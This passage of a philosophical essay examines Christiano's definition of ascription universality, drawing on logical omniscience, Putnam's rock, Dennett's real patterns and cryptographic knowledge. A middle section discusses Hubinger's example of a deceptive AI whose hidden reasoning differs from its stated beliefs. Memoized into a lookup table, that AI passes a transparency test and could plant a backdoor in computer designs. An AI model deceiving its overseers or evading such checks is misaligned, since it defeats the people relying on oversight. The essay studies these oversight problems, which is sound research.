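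This ascription matters a great deal to Christiano, who finds out A's beliefs by asking A. If he allowed it for the wire, A would have to state every truth of mathematics on request. The observer would also trust the wire's table completely, because under the definition a process can know only what is true. So a method that engineers find perfectly reasonable for one purpose would make ascription universality impossible to achieve.

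Omniscience about logic does not always take a lot of computation. Fagin and colleagues imagine an agent called Alice who has narrowed the world down to three possible states. She can check whether any formula built from simple statements with "and", "or" and "not" is true in all three. She therefore counts as knowing every tautology, meaning every formula that is true whatever the facts are, such as "it is raining or it is not". She may be unable to tell which of the formulas she knows are tautologies, but each check takes her little effort. An A that had narrowed the world down to the same three states could match her. Ascribing beliefs to C does harm when it credits C with conclusions that take a lot of computation to reach.

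#### The observer cannot be omniscient either

The same problem arises with the observer, which Christiano represents as a set of expectations. In ordinary probability theory, a statement that is true in every possible case has a probability of 1. An observer that applied this rule to mathematics would be certain of every theorem. A must be certain of whatever the observer is certain of, so A would have to know every theorem even if no one had ascribed any beliefs to C.

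The examples with primes avoid this only because they assume an observer that is unsure whether a particular number is prime. Such an observer is realistic, but ordinary probability theory does not describe it. Christiano admits a similar gap in discussing how a careful reasoner might come to trust an opaque program. He says he lacks a formalization of Bayesian reasoning (updating probabilities on evidence) that really applies to that setting.

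### Counting only what a system can compute

There are several ways to avoid logical omniscience. Fagin and colleagues start with the simplest, which is to stop defining knowledge by possible worlds and list what each agent knows. The list might contain some basic formulas and whatever the agent can derive from them by its own rules. A student could then know that *x* + *a* = *b* without knowing that *x* = *b* − *a*, because nobody has taught him that he can subtract the same quantity from both sides.

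Other approaches keep the possible worlds and change something else. One adds impossible worlds, which could include a world where 113,327 is composite. In another, an agent knows a statement only if the agent is aware of it and it is true in every world the agent considers possible. In a third, an agent knows a statement if it is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible in some frame of mind. This third approach resembles Christiano's treatment of the bilingual system.

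The approach closest to Christiano's concern with work is *algorithmic knowledge*. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, start from the fact that agents often have to act on what they know, and can do so only if they are able to compute it. They divide a process's local state into two parts, an algorithm and some data. The algorithm takes a statement φ together with the data and returns one of three answers:

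- "Yes" means that the process knows φ.
- "No" means that it does not know φ, which is different from knowing that φ is false.
- "?" means that the algorithm cannot work out whether the process knows φ.

The process *algorithmically knows* φ if its algorithm returns "Yes". Knowledge in the earlier sense, which requires no computation, is *implicit*.

Encryption shows the difference between implicit and algorithmic knowledge. Suppose two machines receive the same encrypted message, and only one has the key. The message contains all the information needed to recover the original text, so both machines implicitly know that text, but only the one with the key algorithmically knows it. Similarly, an expert and a novice at blackjack can see the same cards yet know different things, because the expert has a better method for working out whether to take another card.

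The distinction also matters to network designers. Suppose a machine keeps sending a message until it "knows" that the message has arrived. If it receives something from a third machine that could only have been sent after the message arrived, it implicitly knows that it can stop. But it will usually carry on until it receives an acknowledgement, because its program checks only for that. Halpern and colleagues point out that designers often have such a check in mind when they talk about what a machine knows.

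#### Having an algorithm and having the right one

Algorithmic knowledge removes logical omniscience, since an algorithm can return "Yes" for some axioms and "?" for their consequences. But what it means for a process to have an algorithm needs careful definition. A process either knows a given statement or does not, so a trivial algorithm that always returns "Yes" or one that always returns "No" must give the correct answer. The process could run either, but it can't use them to find the answer unless it knows which one to run.

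Halpern and colleagues deal with this by making the algorithm part of the process's local state. Which algorithm the process uses is then a fact about the process, so nobody can pick the right one for it afterwards. The same difficulty arises with the two programs that print opposite answers to whether P equals NP.

A process can still use the wrong algorithm. If its algorithm always returns "Yes", then by the definition the process algorithmically knows Fermat's Last Theorem, along with every falsehood. Halpern and colleagues accept that this is really a notion of belief, because algorithms can make mistakes. To get closer to knowledge, they require the algorithm to be *sound*, meaning that it returns "Yes" only when the process implicitly knows the statement and "No" only when it does not. This rules out the algorithm that always returns "Yes", since it does so even for falsehoods, but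 allows one that always returns "?", since it never returns "Yes" or "No".

Soundness excludes Shah's program only if the test includes false statements. Halpern and colleagues allow soundness to be restricted to the statements one is interested in. If the only such statement is Fermat's Last Theorem, the program's "Yes" is sound, because the theorem is a mathematical truth and every process implicitly knows mathematical truths. The program would then count as knowing the theorem. We therefore need to check a program's answers about other statements before crediting it with knowledge for one right answer.

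#### Whose algorithm is it?

Algorithmic knowledge is attractive for Christiano's purposes because it requires the system itself to compute the answer. The adding program does not algorithmically know which numbers are prime, because no part of it returns "Yes" when asked whether a number is prime.

Most programs, however, do not return "Yes", "No" or "?". A chess program returns moves. To apply the definition to it, an interpreter needs a routine that turns the program's internal state into answers, and the interpreter could hide a primality test in that routine. The definition cannot rule this out, because it sets no boundary between the program's algorithm and the interpreter's. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem. One can treat a cryptographic key as part of a machine's data or as part of its method for decrypting messages, and they leave the choice to whoever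 applies the theory.

The definition also doesn't limit how long the algorithm may run. The theory divides time into rounds and assumes that an algorithm answers within one round, but the person who builds the model again decides how much computing fits into a round. So algorithmic knowledge makes it easier to say what has gone wrong when an interpreter does the computing, but preventing this would take a further rule about which routines an interpreter may use.

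### A deceptive system turned into a lookup table

Admitting as few ascriptions as possible would be the wrong response to these problems, because the definition becomes empty if only harmless ascriptions remain. Suppose the only procedure allowed ascribed the same table to every computation, with a probability of one half for every yes-or-no question. Any A that the observer trusted would then dominate every C. The overseer who rewards the plagiarised story would count as dominating the agent, because the procedure would not ascribe to the agent any knowledge of the book it copied. The same table would do no harm if it were added to other ascriptions.

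This can happen without anybody intending it. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a case in *Nuances with ascription universality*, drawing partly on points Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski made at a workshop. He starts with an AI system that is trying to deceive its programmers. Its stated beliefs differ from its hidden reasoning. Ascribing beliefs to that reasoning would give the programmers information missing from the system's answers, so the system fails the test.

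Hubinger then *memoizes* the system, replacing it with a lookup table that lists every possible input and the output the system would have produced. If the original system received twenty yes-or-no readings, the table would need 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. The table behaves exactly as the system did, so it takes the same deceptive actions. But it does not reason about anything, since it only finds the row for each input and returns the output listed there.

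An interpreter who ascribes beliefs only to a system's internal reasoning will find nothing in the table that conflicts with its stated beliefs. The table therefore passes the test that the original system failed, and anyone relying on the test would wrongly conclude that the table was safe.

Hubinger worries that a trained AI system may resemble an enormous lookup table, though nobody expects a real system to be one. Much of the work that determines a system's outputs takes place during training, and the finished system may simply contain the results. He thinks this could happen through distillation, in which developers train one system to reproduce the behavior of another, usually one that takes more compute to run. If the original system is deceptive, the new one may copy its harmful outputs without any of the reasoning that led to them.

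Some of Christiano's procedures use only a program's outputs, so they work as well on a lookup table as on any other program. Suppose the original system designed computers, and one of its designs contains a hidden backdoor. An interpreter could treat the table as trying to help an attacker, and so ascribe to it the belief that the backdoor will work.

But this would not make the table hard to dominate. An observer who sees only a list of designs has no particular reason to think that a suspicious feature in one of them would work as a backdoor. The observer would also need to know that a capable system worked out the entries, because a suspicious feature in a random entry would almost certainly do nothing. The lookup table is in the same position as the file that might be the work of an expert or a coin-tosser.

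### Ascribing beliefs to the process that made the table

Replying to Hubinger in the comments on the post, Christiano accepts that the table is easy to dominate. He adds that one can ignore any malicious reasoning that went into designing the table when judging whether A dominates the table itself. He thinks the training process that produced the table can be hard to dominate, and that this process, rather than the table, is "what we should be interested in."

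This changes what C stands for but not the definition of dominance. If C is the whole process, it includes the deceptive system that worked out the entries. One can ascribe to that system the belief that the backdoor will work, and the observer has good reason to trust that belief. A must therefore know about the backdoor too. Christiano treats the image labeller the same way.

The reply also explains why arbitrary beliefs don't worry him but lookup tables do. In both cases he asks what work made the beliefs accurate. No work went into making the opinions about God accurate, so A has nothing to match, but a great deal went into making the lookup table accurate, and A has to match whatever did that work.

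Hubinger did not think the problem was hard to solve on paper. Any definition would work if it also ascribed beliefs to a system based on the beliefs of whatever helped create it. He worried more about guarantees for real systems. Even if researchers could make everything inside a finished AI system transparent, that might not be enough unless they could make its training equally transparent.

The change also makes A's task larger. Training a neural network involves running it on a vast number of examples, so an overseer even slightly more powerful than the training process must be far more powerful than the finished network.

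It is also unclear how far back C should extend. Suppose a person wrote the malicious table by hand. C would then have to include that person, which Christiano's definition allows, since C can be any process. But A must dominate every reasonable ascription of beliefs to C, so A would have to know whatever that person knows, including childhood memories that had no influence on the table. To avoid this, C would have to include only the part of the person's thinking that went into the table, and somebody would have to decide which part that was. A trained network raises the same question about the people who wrote its training text. Neither Hubinger nor Christiano gives a rule for where to stop.

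### Comparing a system with itself

Hubinger's post also changes the definition. Christiano compares A with other computations simple enough for A to match. Hubinger compares a system's explicit beliefs with the beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to that same system, and calls the system ascription universal if its explicit beliefs contain as much information, relative to what we currently know, as any other ascription. On this version, ascription universality is a kind of honesty or transparency.

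Christiano noticed the difference and thought Hubinger's version was "probably a better approach in the long run", though he found it slightly harder to use for the arguments in his own posts. He expected the right definition to be usable both for informed oversight and for making HCH secure. He also mentioned that Geoffrey Irving, his colleague at OpenAI, had been calling a similar property *belief closure*.

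If we compare a system with itself, we don't have to say how much more powerful A should be than C. But it matters just as much which ascriptions we allow. If an interpreter may credit a system with every consequence of its beliefs, every system will count as dishonest, because none can state everything it "believes". An interpreter who may look only at internal reasoning will count the deceptive lookup table as honest.

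A program can also be honest in this sense but useless. An observer who knows the code of the program that always answers "Yes" learns nothing about the world from its explicit beliefs, and would learn nothing from any other beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to it, so the program passes. Under Christiano's original version, it still could not serve as an overseer, because the observer must also adopt A's answers, and no observer would believe that Fermat's Last Theorem is both true and false.

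## What rules would separate a reasonable ascription from a gerrymandered one?

Christiano's definition and Hubinger's both need a rule about which ascriptions count. Politicians gerrymander an electoral district by redrawing its boundary to include the voters they want. An interpreter can similarly adjust a translation case by case until it yields the desired beliefs. Philosophers were arguing about an extreme example, interpreting a rock, long before Christiano's post.

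### A rock that tests for primes

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each. A system is open if its surroundings can affect it, as sunlight warms a rock. Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If a rock runs every program, that view implies that rocks have minds.

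*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) describes Putnam's construction before criticizing it. Putnam takes an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. He assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because outside radiation keeps altering it. Let s₁ be the set of physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. Since no state repeats, these sets do not overlap. The interpreter counts the rock as in state A whenever its physical state belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state B whenever it belongs to s₂, s₄ or s₆, so the rock alternates between A and B as the automaton requires.

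A more complicated automaton is no harder for the interpreter. The last column below replaces A and B with the first steps of a test of whether 113,327 is prime.

| Minute beginning | Physical states of the rock | Putnam's automaton | Test of 113,327 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | Divide by 2: remainder 1 |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | Divide by 3: remainder 2 |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | Divide by 4: remainder 3 |
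| 12:03 | s₄ | B | Divide by 5: remainder 2 |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | Divide by 6: remainder 5 |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | Divide by 7: remainder 4 |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | Divide by 8: remainder 7 |

At one division a minute, the rock reaches the last division, by 336, at 17:34. A minute later it enters the state that the interpreter has labelled "prime". The interpreter could just as well have used a test of 113,325, which would end at the second row because 3 divides that number, and the rock would have behaved the same way.

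The rock contributes only a supply of distinct states. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that consecutive integers would do as well, if we match step N of the machine with the integer N. That mapping only lists the steps of the computation, so somebody has to work them out first.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's rock does not support the right counterfactuals. If a system implements an automaton, then whenever it is in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it must go on to a state that counts as B. Chalmers does not rely on the objection that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is an unnatural jumble of states, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support that objection.

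The rock fails this in two ways. First, if a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have entered a physical state outside all seven sets, and the interpreter's translation would not have applied to it. Second, Putnam's argument that the rock's state in one minute determines its state in the next also uses the conditions around the rock during that next minute. Chalmers considers this illegitimate, because the next state is trivially fixed if those conditions are given in advance.

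The second failure is that Putnam's mapping reproduces only a *trace*, the sequence of states on a single run, and leaves out the states that the automaton does not visit on that run. A primality test has a state for "factor found", which it never enters when the number is 113,327. The machine's rule still covers that state, but nothing in the rock corresponds to that part of the rule.

Chalmers then shows that a system can easily meet both demands. Suppose it contains a clock, which reliably goes through a sequence of new states regardless of its surroundings, and a dial, which stays at whatever setting someone gives it. (Marks on a rock could serve as the dial.) With the dial at 1, the interpreter labels the clock's successive states as the steps in testing 113,327. With the dial at 2, the interpreter labels the same clock states as the steps in testing 113,325, which include "factor found".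 So if someone had set the dial to 2, the system would have gone through the other test. By this method, any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers concludes that automata without input have too little structure to describe a mind. Adding input rules out the clock and dial, because the clock runs the same way whatever the input. But the problem returns if the system has a memory of its inputs. Suppose a machine prints 0 for every input, and we add a dial and a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. The interpreter can map each memory state to the state a second machine would have reached after the same inputs. If the second machine tests every number for primality and then prints 0 whatever the result, the first machine counts as implementing it without ever testing a number. Chalmers finds this quite counterintuitive.

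His solution is to require structured states. Each state is a list of components, each component occupies its own region of the physical system, and each component's next value depends on the others as the automaton specifies. In a primality tester, for example, one component might hold the current divisor and another the remainder. If someone changed the divisor from 7 to 9, the remainder would have to change from 4 to 8. The parts of a memory that only records inputs don't affect one another in this way.

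One kind of false implementation remains. In a machine with three components, every component could absorb a copy of all three at each step, which would keep enough information for the interpreter to label the parts as required. But the machine would triple in size at each step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers thinks no such system is physically possible, though he would still like to exclude it in principle. He suggests requiring one uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, or requiring states to be causally relevant, and leaves the details as a challenge.

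This remaining case is only a minor problem for Christiano's definition, because A[C] grows with C. An overseer for such an enlarged machine would have more than enough computing power to do the original computation itself.

Two further arguments limit Chalmers's reply. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) claims only that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it runs a program. Putnam's rock is therefore still a problem for anyone who thinks that going through the steps is all that matters. Shagrir argues that the available theories of implementation allow one system to implement several different complex automata at once. Shagrir's argument would not be a problem for Christiano, who does not need a single correct description of C.

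### Three cases for comparing the rules

Chalmers asks when a physical object runs a given automaton. If C is a program on a computer, that question is usually settled, but the interpreter can still choose how to translate the program's states into claims about the world. We can apply the same demands to that translation by asking whether it would still have worked if C had received a different input, and whether C has parts that play the roles the translation gives them.

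To compare this rule with others, consider the belief that 113,327 is prime, ascribed to each of these in turn:

- a constant program, which prints 1 for every number, where the interpreter reads 1 as "prime"
- the rock, under the mapping in the table above
- a working tester, which prints 1 only if it has divided by every number up to the square root and found no factor.

A satisfactory rule must allow us to ascribe the belief to the tester, since otherwise A could ignore something that C has found out. It must also forbid ascribing the belief to the rock, since otherwise A would have to know whatever the interpreter chose to write in the last column. The constant program matters less, because ascribing the belief to it is harmless if the observer knows how it works.

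Chalmers's demands give the intuitive result in all three cases. They rule out the constant program, which would also have printed 1 for 113,325, and the rock, which has only a trace. They accept the tester because it responds correctly to other numbers through parts that interact as they should. But applying these demands requires an automaton to compare the system with, and nobody has a specification of the reasoning that a program found by search is supposed to implement. A belief such as "this picture shows a dog" also does not specify any components whose interactions one could check, so the requirement of structured states cannot be applied.

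### Who did the hard work?

Christiano's own rule, in *Towards formalizing universality*, is an intuition that the ascription itself should not do the "hard work". In practice, he judges new procedures by their resemblance to his list of examples.

The rule easily excludes the ascription to the rock, because the interpreter has to do all 335 divisions to write the last column of the table, and the rock does none. The tester program does the divisions itself, so the interpreter only has to know that 1 means "prime".

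The constant program is harder to exclude. Shah excluded a similar program because the hard work would lie in the ascription. But here the interpreter only has to take the program's output at face value, which is one of the procedures on Christiano's list. Nobody did any hard work, so a rule against interpreters doing it gives no reason to exclude the belief. One could instead require C to have done the work, but that leads back to defining knowledge.

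The word "hard" also has no defined scale. An interpreter may have to do a great deal of calculation to work out from thousands of chess moves that a program values a pawn at 3 tempi. Christiano still counts that ascription as reasonable, presumably because the answer comes from the program's moves. Effort alone is therefore a poor measure, and a rule has to distinguish between the effort of reading an answer and the effort of producing it.

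### A rule from literary criticism

Adam Shimi, who wrote a detailed explanation of Christiano's proposal, used Umberto Eco's work as a model. Eco held that an interpretation of a text is acceptable as long as it is consistent with the text. According to Bianchi and Vassallo (2015), he emphasised the relationship between the reader and the text in several books, including *The Limits of Interpretation* (1990). In Eco's view, a reader need not discover what the author meant. By analogy, an interpreter of C need not discover what C "really" believes.

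In Shimi's version, the ascribed beliefs should not contradict the computation, should explain it, and should not be stronger than it justifies. He presents these conditions as a guide to intuition, not a definition. He adds that a reasonable ascription need not be one that common sense would suggest.

The first condition is weak. Nothing the rock does between 12:00 and 17:35 can contradict the interpreter's labels, because the interpreter assigned them to whatever the rock did. An ascription to a program is easier to test than an interpretation of a poem, since one can run the program again on new inputs. But if the new outputs don't fit, the interpreter can still keep the ascription by changing the supposed link between the program's beliefs and its outputs.

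Requiring an ascription to explain the system's behavior rules out more ascriptions. Saying that the rock is testing 113,327 for factors doesn't explain why it was in one physical state at 12:03 and another at 12:04. The weather does. But an interpreter can offer an explanation of sorts for the constant program by saying that it prints 1 because it believes every number is prime. This explanation fits every output the program will ever produce.

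So the third condition has to exclude the constant program. The objection to its "belief" is that the program never checked anything, so has no justification for it. That may well be right, but it brings back the notion of justified belief, which Christiano had hoped to do without. The third condition also has to exclude logical omniscience, which Christiano gives as an example of an unreasonable ascription. The axioms of arithmetic justify the claim that 113,327 is prime, so "justifies" would have to mean something narrower than "implies", and Shimi does not say what.

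### Replacing belief with information that shapes action

Maggie Hayes would rather drop the word "belief". In *Universality and the “Filter”* (2021), she counts sixty uses of it in Christiano's attempt at a formalisation. She objects that he uses it to mean several different things, and that people ordinarily mean something else by it.

Hayes replaces it with a list of *action-shaping intelligible information*, made up of sentences such as "the sky is blue". A computation receives the state of the world as input and takes a set of actions, such as printing a sentence or wiping another computer's memory. Its action-shaping information is the part of the input that determines which actions it takes. Universality then requires A to have at least the information on C's list. Hayes concedes that her version is more cumbersome.

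This rule handles the constant program better than the previous two. The input doesn't affect what the program prints, so the program has no action-shaping information about numbers. The rock has none either, because its states depend on sunlight and air temperature, not on whether 113,327 is prime.

The rule depends on what "determines" means. Hayes says that the definition needs a causal constraint, since otherwise the list could include any number of facts unrelated to the computation's actions, but she does not supply one. This gap matters most for the working primality tester, because no experiment can change whether a number is prime. If only changeable facts can determine an action, the tester has no information about primes, yet the rule must allow that it does. Asking instead what the tester would have printed had 113,327 been composite raises the problem of logical counterfactuals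 again.

Varying the input would show that the tester prints 1 for exactly the prime numbers. A whole number *n* above 1 is prime if and only if it divides (*n* − 1)! + 1, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1, so the tester also prints 1 for exactly the numbers with that property. Its outputs therefore give no reason to put "113,327 is prime" on its list and leave off "113,327 divides 113,326! + 1", though few people would say that a program which only does trial division knows the second fact. Hayes thinks the list might be unique in special circumstances under some theories of causality. Such a theory could distinguish these two sentences only if it took into account how the program reaches its output.

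Her rule also excludes anything C has worked out but not yet acted on, such as the model of human psychology that Flint feared his vacuum cleaner might build.

### Beliefs that make behaviour easier to describe

The rule with the clearest test, from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), is that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than listing them. He thinks beliefs are real in this sense, since someone who ascribes them can describe and predict behaviour far more briefly than someone who tracks every physical detail.

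Dennett's simplest example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots and then ten white ones repeating along each row. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. "Ten black, ten white, repeat, except at dots 57 and 88" takes far fewer, since it takes about ten bits to specify which of the 900 dots is an exception. If a quarter of the dots break the pattern, listing the 225 exceptions one at a time would take more bits than listing every dot. A more efficient code could still describe the exceptions in about 730 bits, so there is a pattern even then. If half the dots are exceptions, describing them takes as many bits as listing every dot.

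Dennett argues that giving each picture a name and transmitting only the name saves no bits in general. The system needs a name for each of the 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures of 900 dots, so the longest names need 900 bits. Putnam's mapping has the same problem. It attaches a label to each minute of the rock's history, but anyone who wants to know the next physical state still has to wait and record it, so the labels only make the record longer.

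For comparison, a chess program could run in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A large enough pattern of cells can act as a computer, and one estimate that Dennett quotes puts a self-reproducing pattern containing such a computer at about 10¹³ cells. An observer who recognises the chess program can guess its next move by asking what a good player would do. Without the chess interpretation, the observer would have to update trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations. Ascribing beliefs to the program therefore saves an enormous amount of computation and lets the observer commit to a prediction before seeing the move.

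The test is less effective against the constant program. If the program runs on a million numbers, a raw record of its outputs takes a million bits, while "It believes that every number is prime, and prints 1 for primes" takes one line. By Dennett's criterion, any description of the outputs shorter than the raw record describes a real pattern, so the ascription passes. That ascription is harmless, but a harmful one, "This program knows every truth of science but reports only sums", also passes, because it compresses the outputs of an adding program.

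The obvious repair to Dennett's rule is to require each part of a description to help predict the program's outputs. Everything about science can be cut from the description of the adding program, because the rest still predicts every output. Primality can be cut from the description of the constant program, because "it prints 1" is enough. It has to stay in the description of the working tester, because nobody can predict the tester's outputs in a few words without mentioning primes or something equivalent. With this repair, the rule gives the right result in all three cases.

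The repair excludes idle knowledge, as Hayes's rule does, but it requires a lot of behaviour to describe. Christiano's image labeller outputs one label, which is too short to compress, so the interpreter would have to include the program's outputs on other images or a record of its internal states. The beliefs in a short description can also be false. If a program is consistently wrong about something, ascribing the error to it compresses its behaviour just as well, though an observer would have no reason to learn from it.

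Dennett expects good interpretations to conflict. Brown and Jones each ascribe beliefs to a woman called Ella and bet on what she will do. Both win more often than chance, yet they disagree about particular cases, such as whether she will order the steak or the lobster, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which set of beliefs is hers. He still rejects interpretations that can be kept only by adding ever more elaborate excuses, such as that Ella mistook the bullets in a gun for foil-wrapped chocolates. Each excuse makes the description longer. Christiano's definition is compatible with conflicting interpretations, because his A has to dominate both Brown's table and Jones's.

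Millhouse (2021) wants a more realist version of Dennett's account, and measures the interpretation's complexity instead of the data's. On his criterion, a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation from the system's physical states. A long list of labels for the rock would fail. But if only the program's length matters, an interpreter can ignore the rock and generate the labels with a primality test, which takes only a few lines of code.

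### The results side by side

| Rule | Constant program | Rock under Putnam's mapping | Working tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| C must respond correctly in other circumstances and have suitably structured states | Excluded: it would print 1 for a composite number too | Excluded: the mapping covers only one run | Admitted: it responds correctly, through parts that interact as they should |
| The interpreter must not do the hard work | Admitted: reading 1 as "prime" takes no work | Excluded: the interpreter does all the divisions | Admitted: the program does the divisions |
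| The beliefs must fit C, explain it and claim no more than it justifies | Excluded, but only given a prior notion of justified belief | Excluded: the labels do not explain the rock's changes | Admitted: the divisions justify the belief |
| Only information that shapes C's actions counts | Excluded: the input makes no difference | Excluded: the number makes no difference to the rock | Undecided without a theory of how arithmetical facts shape actions |
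| The description must be shorter than the raw record | Admitted: one line replaces a million outputs | Excluded: the labels lengthen the record | Admitted: primality predicts the outputs |
| As above, and every part must pay its way | Excluded: "it prints 1" predicts as well | Excluded, for the same reason as above | Admitted, for the same reason as above |

Every rule excludes the rock, so Putnam's example can't distinguish between them. A program that copies its input is a harder test. Given 113,327, it prints 113,327. The interpreter runs a primality test on whatever the program prints, and credits the program with believing the result. This translation is right for every possible input, so it satisfies the rule that requires correct responses in other circumstances. The ascribed belief names no components, so there is no structure to check. The number affects what the program prints,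 but without a causal theory one cannot say whether its primality does. The hard-work rule excludes the ascription. The repaired version of Dennett's test does too, because "it prints what it receives" predicts the program's behavior just as well.

These two rules give different results for knowledge that C has but does not use. If the vacuum cleaner has stored a usable model of its owners' psychology, an interpreter may be able to read it without much effort, so it counts as knowledge under the hard-work rule. It does not count under the repaired compression test, applied to the machine's behaviour. An overseer has more reason to fear missing knowledge that C has than ascribing knowledge it lacks, which is an argument for keeping Christiano's rule and trying to make it precise.

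An example from Christiano shows how difficult that will be. A program predicts the future by simulating, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. He assumes that some reasonable procedure would ascribe beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program, but admits that the vagueness of "reasonable" is a problem here. The program's memory holds only the positions and movements of atoms, so an interpreter would need a great deal of effort to find Alice among them and work out from the motion of the air what she is about to say. Yet an interpreter who has the simulation's results can learn what Alice will say with far less work than it would take to simulate the room from scratch, whereas an interpreter who has a complete record of the rock must still do all 335 divisions.

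## Can a limit on the interpreter's own computing keep it from supplying the beliefs?

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, suggests a way to turn the difference between the simulated room and the rock into a rule. We limit how much computing the interpreter can do and check whether access to C helps it.

### A waterfall that plays chess

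The computer scientist Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, applies this idea to an example similar to Putnam's rock. A waterfall takes each initial state of its water to a final state and, if the laws of physics are reversible, never takes two initial states to the same final one. An interpreter can number three initial states 1, 2 and 3, then number their final states so that the waterfall turns 1 into 3, 2 into 1 and 3 into 2. The same method works for any number of states and any reshuffling, and a reshuffling can encode a way of choosing chess moves. The philosopher John Searle and others concluded that a computation has meaning only relative to an observer.

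Aaronson replies by considering how someone would use a waterfall to play chess. The player would have to translate the board position into an initial state of the water, then translate the final state into a good move. Aaronson thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any procedure for doing this would solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for every chess algorithm that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't use it and needs similar time and memory.

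Both translations must count toward the player's computing limit. Otherwise, the player could encode each position as a state that already contains the best move. Aaronson compares this to factoring, which would be trivial if every number were written as a list of its prime factors.

kenko (2013), a commenter in an online discussion of the essay, asked why the trouble an observer has to take should matter to whether a computation has a meaning. This is a fair objection if the question is what the waterfall really computes. Christiano does not assume that such questions have answers. He needs to exclude tables that would teach the observer something C did nothing to work out, and for that purpose it does matter who put in the effort.

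### Comparing C with a useless stand-in

Aaronson's conjecture suggests a test for any computation. Choose a set of questions and a budget of steps. Find out how many of the questions an interpreter can get right within the budget if it has access to C. Then replace C with something useless, such as the waterfall, and find out how well an interpreter can do with the same budget. C's contribution is the difference

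max s(*I*, C) − max s(*J*, Z),

where s(*I*, C) is the share of questions that interpreter *I* gets right with access to C, Z is the useless stand-in, and each maximum covers all interpreters within the budget.

*J* may be a different program from *I*. If the same interpreter had to work with both C and the waterfall, one could write an interpreter that does all the divisions itself but outputs answers only when it is connected to C. It would do badly with the waterfall, and C would be credited with divisions that the interpreter did.

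Suppose the questions are whether odd numbers near 113,327 are prime, and the budget allows one run of C and ten divisions. With the working tester from the last section, the interpreter gets every answer right by reading the output. With a rock in place of the tester, the interpreter can divide by the ten smallest odd primes, 3 to 31, which finds a factor for about 69% of the numbers. If it answers "prime" for the rest, it is correct for about 56% of them, which brings its total to about 87%. Compared with this strategy, the tester adds about 13 percentage points of accuracy.

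The program that always prints 1 and the program that copies its input contribute nothing, because neither saves the interpreter any divisions. The comparison therefore excludes the constant program's "belief" that 113,327 is prime, which a simple ban on hard computation by the interpreter would allow.

A program that prints 0 for primes and 1 for composites scores as well as the working tester, because the interpreter can swap the labels. The test therefore includes a principle of charity. The interpreter that scores best is the one that makes C's outputs come out true, so C never counts as mistaken. This matters little for dominance, because an observer has no reason to adopt beliefs it expects to be false.

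A program that only checks whether a number is divisible by 3 is a more awkward case. An interpreter with access to it can use its ten divisions on the primes from 5 to 37, which raises its score by just under one point. The interpreter still works out most of the resulting table itself. A positive difference therefore shows that C helped, but it doesn't separate C's beliefs from the interpreter's.

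### What a machine knows in cryptography

Cryptographers have a precise definition of knowledge that also limits the interpreter's computing. They needed it for protocols such as one in which a user logs in to a distant computer by proving that she knows a secret number without revealing it. The computer must distinguish her from an impostor, which requires defining what it means for the machine it is communicating with to know the number.

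Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, treated knowledge as relative to a model of computation with specified resources, in contrast to models in which everyone is logically omniscient. On their account, a message conveys knowledge only if it contains the result of a computation the recipient could not have carried out. A thousand random bits convey no knowledge, because the recipient could have generated such bits by tossing coins.

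They illustrate this with a reporter who is deciding whether to call a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could make up conversations that nobody could tell from real ones, the officer would tell him nothing he couldn't produce himself, so he wouldn't need to call. If what he makes up would match an honest conversation with probability 1/4, the officer could give him at most two bits of new information.

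In the journal version of *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) say that a prover should not help the other party, the verifier, "compute anything much faster than before". In a proof that meets this standard, called *zero-knowledge*, the verifier learns essentially nothing except that the claim is true. To show that a proof is zero-knowledge, one describes a program that produces the same kind of conversation without the prover. This resembles the comparison with a waterfall, except that nothing takes the prover's place.

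#### Extracting a secret

The 1985 work contained the idea of a proof that somebody knows something, but did not formally define it. Bellare and Goldreich criticised earlier attempts at a definition, including one by Feige, Fiat and Shamir, and gave their own in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992). Under their definition, a prover knows a secret if an efficient program, called a *knowledge extractor*, can compute the secret by using the prover as a subroutine. The extractor can start the prover, send it messages, and rewind it to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different message.

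A protocol that Claus-Peter Schnorr designed for smart cards shows how this works, and small numbers are enough to illustrate it. The remainders of the powers of 2 after division by 23 repeat every eleven steps, because 2¹¹ = 2048 = 89 × 23 + 1. Adding a multiple of 11 to the exponent therefore leaves the remainder unchanged. The prover's secret is the exponent *x* = 4. Everyone knows the public key, 2⁴ = 16.

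1. The prover picks a random exponent *k* = 6 and sends the remainder of 2⁶ = 64, which is 18. This is its *commitment*.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge *c* between 0 and 10.
3. The prover responds with *r* = *k* + *cx*, reduced modulo 11 (that is, the remainder after dividing by 11).
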